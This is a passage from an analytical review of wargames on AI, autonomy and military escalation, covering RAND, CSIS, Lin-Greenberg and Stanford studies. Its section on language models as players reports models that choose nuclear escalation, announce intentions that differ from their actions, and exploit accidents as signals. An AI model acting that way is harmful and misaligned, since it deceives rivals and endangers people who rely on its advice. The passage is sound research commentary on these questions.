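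The Soviet Union may have bought time in a more alarming way, with a system called Perimeter. Former Soviet officers give differing accounts of it, but it basically worked like this. Leaders could activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and no order to halt arrived within a set period, it would transfer launch authority to officers in a bunker, who would make the final decision. According to Horowitz and colleagues, it was meant to relieve Soviet leaders of the pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning, because retaliation could follow even if an attack killed them.

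These arguments conflict with Laird's less than they appear to. Laird is concerned with weapons that choose and attack targets, while Horowitz and colleagues hope to gain much of the time through better analysis and communications. A country could automate its analysis of radar data and still require a person to approve every shot.

But better analysis depends on honest data. During the Cold War, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed VRYAN, a computer program meant to warn leaders when they would need to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to supply reports that matched their leaders' beliefs, so the program's results made the leaders more afraid.

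The extra time may also disappear once a rival automates. Horowitz and colleagues observe that faster reactions could help when only one side has them and do harm when both sides have them. In the example of the incoming missiles, if a rival's faster forces cut the warning from fifteen minutes to nine, the leaders would again have six minutes.

### RAND's recommendations

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* recommends that researchers develop deterrence theory and related frameworks to account explicitly for AI and autonomous systems. It also recommends that planners evaluate the likelihood that new systems and new operating concepts (the ways forces intend to fight) will cause escalation. Finally, it calls for wargames on additional scenarios, at both the operational level, where commanders run campaigns, and the strategic level, where governments set their aims.

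Operating concepts need their own evaluation because the same machine can be harmless in one role and provocative in another. An unarmed underwater drone that maps its owner's harbour should worry nobody. If the owner sends it to follow a rival's missile submarines, it could cause the fear for nuclear forces that Laird describes.

Wong told RAND that governments should ask whether some systems are inherently more escalatory before fielding them and ending up in a crisis. The report's recommendations would lead governments to ask that question earlier, but none calls for a ban or a delay, so a navy could find that a new drone was highly escalatory and still buy it.

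## Later citations, wargames and experiments

### How others have cited the study

Three works that cite the 2020 study use it differently. Junichi Fukuda's article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation relies most on the wargame. He reports the moves as events in a single game, but treats them as evidence about real forces when he draws a lesson from the coalition's passivity. The game is awkward to cite in favour of human control, because the side that kept people in charge withdrew.

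Sacks cites the study's theory as evidence about how real autonomous systems may escalate, although RAND makes only a prediction about this.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on future defence planning, lists the study among its references, along with an article on "wormhole escalation" in the nuclear age. The listing alone does not show that the paper endorses the game's findings.

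The idea that machine speed causes escalation also appears in works that don't discuss the game. CSIS mentions the claim that fast autonomous weapons could cause inadvertent escalation, then objects that researchers had explored such arguments only through literature reviews, scenarios and "illustrative wargames". The 2020 game fits that description, though CSIS may not have had it in mind. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, counts the speed of AI-enabled warfare among several possible risks to nuclear stability, but considers the evidence too thin for even a weak empirical claim. His opening list of earlier research includes two other RAND studies but not this one.

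### Losing a drone and losing a crew

The 2020 game could not show whether a crew aboard the cargo ship would have changed what happened. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, compared crewed and uncrewed aircraft, starting from two incidents in 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet with people aboard, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two incidents may have differed in other ways, so he designed a game in which only the aircraft changed.

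He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them into seven teams. Each team played the planning staff of a US air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

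None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three that lost a crew did. The drone teams preferred measures such as a diplomatic protest, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. One of these teams agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Seven games are very few, but the split is unlikely to be chance. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would be a one in 35 chance that the three teams favouring strikes were exactly the three that lost a crew.

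Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar case. They also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to an attack on a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived, so deaths do not explain the whole difference.

These results support the reasoning behind RAND's finding that manned systems may be better for deterrence, because an attacker who expects a mild response has less reason to hold back. They also fit Wong's remark that the 2020 game changed once sailors had died. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players might be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones.

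But the results suggest that attacks on unmanned systems do not always lead to a wider conflict. Lin-Greenberg's drone teams would not bomb the missile site, whereas the coalition in the 2020 game sank a submarine with its crew. This is most likely because each drone team had lost one aircraft, while the coalition had lost a cargo ship and several aircraft during a campaign against its shipping. Lin-Greenberg warns that repeated losses could bring harsher responses, perhaps sooner from a state with few drones. One of his drone teams threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again.

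The drones in his study also had human pilots on the ground, so his results cover only the half of RAND's comparison that concerns who is present on the battlefield. They don't show what happens when machines make the decisions.

### Facing a rival whose AI is unknown

The CSIS games of 2023 bear on RAND's broader claim that widespread AI could cause inadvertent escalation and make crises less stable. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, acted for Green State in a crisis with Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival threatening Green's ally. CSIS randomly divided them into two groups and gave only one an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities. Purple's moves followed a script that made the crisis worse whatever the players did.

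In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The groups did not differ significantly in their mix of diplomatic, economic, military and information measures, or in how much pressure they applied overall. They may still have differed in style. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest grade of response ten times, against four in the other group. Players who didn't know chose mid-level moves that would test Purple's reaction 23 times, against 14 among those who knew.

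Purple then fired missiles at the ally's bases, and in the third round it struck Green's early-warning radars and airfields. The groups still gave similar ratings of the risk of nuclear escalation. But the group that didn't know about Purple's AI now chose significantly more aggressive conventional retaliation. Its players argued that hitting hard would stop the conflict from growing.

CSIS's conclusion that AI "does not pose risks on its own" goes further than its games can support. With 29 players, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. Purple had AI in both versions, so the games cannot show whether a rival without it would have provoked less escalation. The one statistically significant difference could be due to chance, because CSIS reports at least six comparisons. If they were independent and used the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive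 would be about one in four.

The games therefore limit RAND's broad claim without contradicting it. They give some support to its narrower argument that deterrence now requires understanding machines as well as people. Players who knew about Purple's AI worried that its automated warning systems might mistake extra surveillance flights for deliberate escalation. They later discussed attacking the systems that supported Purple's decisions, partly to slow the crisis. The other group targeted Purple's weapons instead. The games did not test RAND's finding about speed, because the players took turns and had time to talk.

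### A misfire near Taiwan

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave an AI-enabled weapon to the players' own side. In the game, set in 2026, many small Chinese militia boats confront an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near the Taiwan Strait. Teams of players advise the US president, who puts protecting American service members first, limiting damage to the ships second and avoiding escalation third.

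In the first move, each team recommended rules for using the new weapon. The rules could let the AI select targets and fire by itself, let it select targets but leave the decision to fire to a person, or leave both decisions to people. The researchers told each team, at random, that the weapon's accuracy was high or low and that its crew was well or poorly trained. Before the second move, every team learned that the president had put the weapon on automatic and that a misfire had caused casualties among the Chinese militia. China then tried either to escalate or to preserve the status quo, again at random.

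Lamparth and colleagues first reported results from 107 people in 21 teams. China's behaviour affected the teams' choices, while the weapon's accuracy showed only a weak tendency to do so. In a later version of the paper, which covers 214 people in 48 teams, neither accuracy nor training had a detectable effect on the human players.

The misfire is the part of the game most relevant to RAND's study, because it is a clear case of accidental escalation. Since every team faced it, the game cannot show whether autonomous weapons make such accidents more likely, or whether a crisis without one would have gone better. But the players' choices depended on how China behaved afterwards, which suggests that an accident does not necessarily determine what happens next. This limits the claim that autonomous systems destabilise crises, because much still depends on how people respond.

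The result for accuracy and training offers less support for RAND's recommendation that planners evaluate new systems. The players in this game had information about the weapon's quality, but it made no detectable difference to their choices. If real advisers behaved the same way, a good evaluation might do little to change how a navy used the weapon in a crisis.

Lamparth and colleagues also found that teams that acted aggressively in the first move had a 94 percent chance of doing so again in the second, compared with 65 percent for teams that began with de-escalatory choices. They classed deterrence, defence and intelligence gathering as aggressive, so the 65 percent may include teams that did not choose to attack.

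### Language models as players

Lamparth and colleagues also had language models simulate teams of players in the same game. The three models, all now long out of date, matched the humans' frequency of choice on nine to 16 of the 21 possible actions. But describing every simulated player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the results.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models play against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash acted as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

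Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95 percent of the games. Each model used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 percent of its games. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when they were losing.

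Payne also built accidents into the game. The program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only that model was told. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened this way. Some models tried to take advantage of their accidents, reasoning that the rival would now think them reckless. Using an accident as a signal after the fact blurs the line between accidental and deliberate escalation.

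Deadlines made a large difference to one model, GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too, so Payne cannot fully isolate the effect of the deadlines. The pressure came from knowing which turn would be the last, which is different from having too little time to think.

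Payne's models read a written account of a crisis, reasoned about it in words and made the decisions of a head of government. Most of the autonomous systems that RAND imagined in 2020, such as a ship's missile defence, were different. The closest counterpart in the 2020 game is Laoshi, the Chinese decision-support system, but it advised people rather than making the decisions itself.

RAND expected machines to misread signals, and Payne's models did sometimes misjudge their rivals, particularly near deadlines. But they also discussed signals at length and tracked whether their rivals' actions matched their words, and they often kept escalating even when they understood the danger. In one game, Claude recognised that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it recognised a dangerous spiral and sharply escalated anyway.

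Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating wargames played by language models as evidence about human conflict. They say tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of Payne's games, but argue that such games "provide data on large language models". They think the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. The private discussions in which officials express doubts rarely become training data.

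The objection is right about human behaviour, and Panda and Reddie acknowledge that Payne makes the same distinction. Payne's games can't show how a Japanese prime minister would react to a sunken cargo ship. They are more relevant to what an AI adviser might recommend, which researchers are still studying. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which evaluates models in scenarios about escalation and arms control, cites both Payne and the Stanford game.

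League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, accept that games between models reveal little about people, but they want to study AI because they expect it to take part in real decisions. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran their own game about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. The models avoided war, and did so again after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

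This suggests that the instructions may matter more than the model's training. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they let the models write their own moves, whereas Payne had them choose from a menu. They cannot tell which difference from his design mattered. They propose running a few hundred games with one fixed model and one scenario, varying only whether players have a set goal and whether they choose from a menu.

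Running a wargame many times would not remove a model's biases, because every copy of the model shares them. League and Dawson therefore want to calibrate the models against human players, historical cases and mathematically optimal strategies. Historical cases need to be used carefully, because a model may repeat what actually happened. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

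Given their result, human players in the 2020 game might have moved towards escalation even if neither side had autonomous systems, because China's declared aim was to impose its will on the region.
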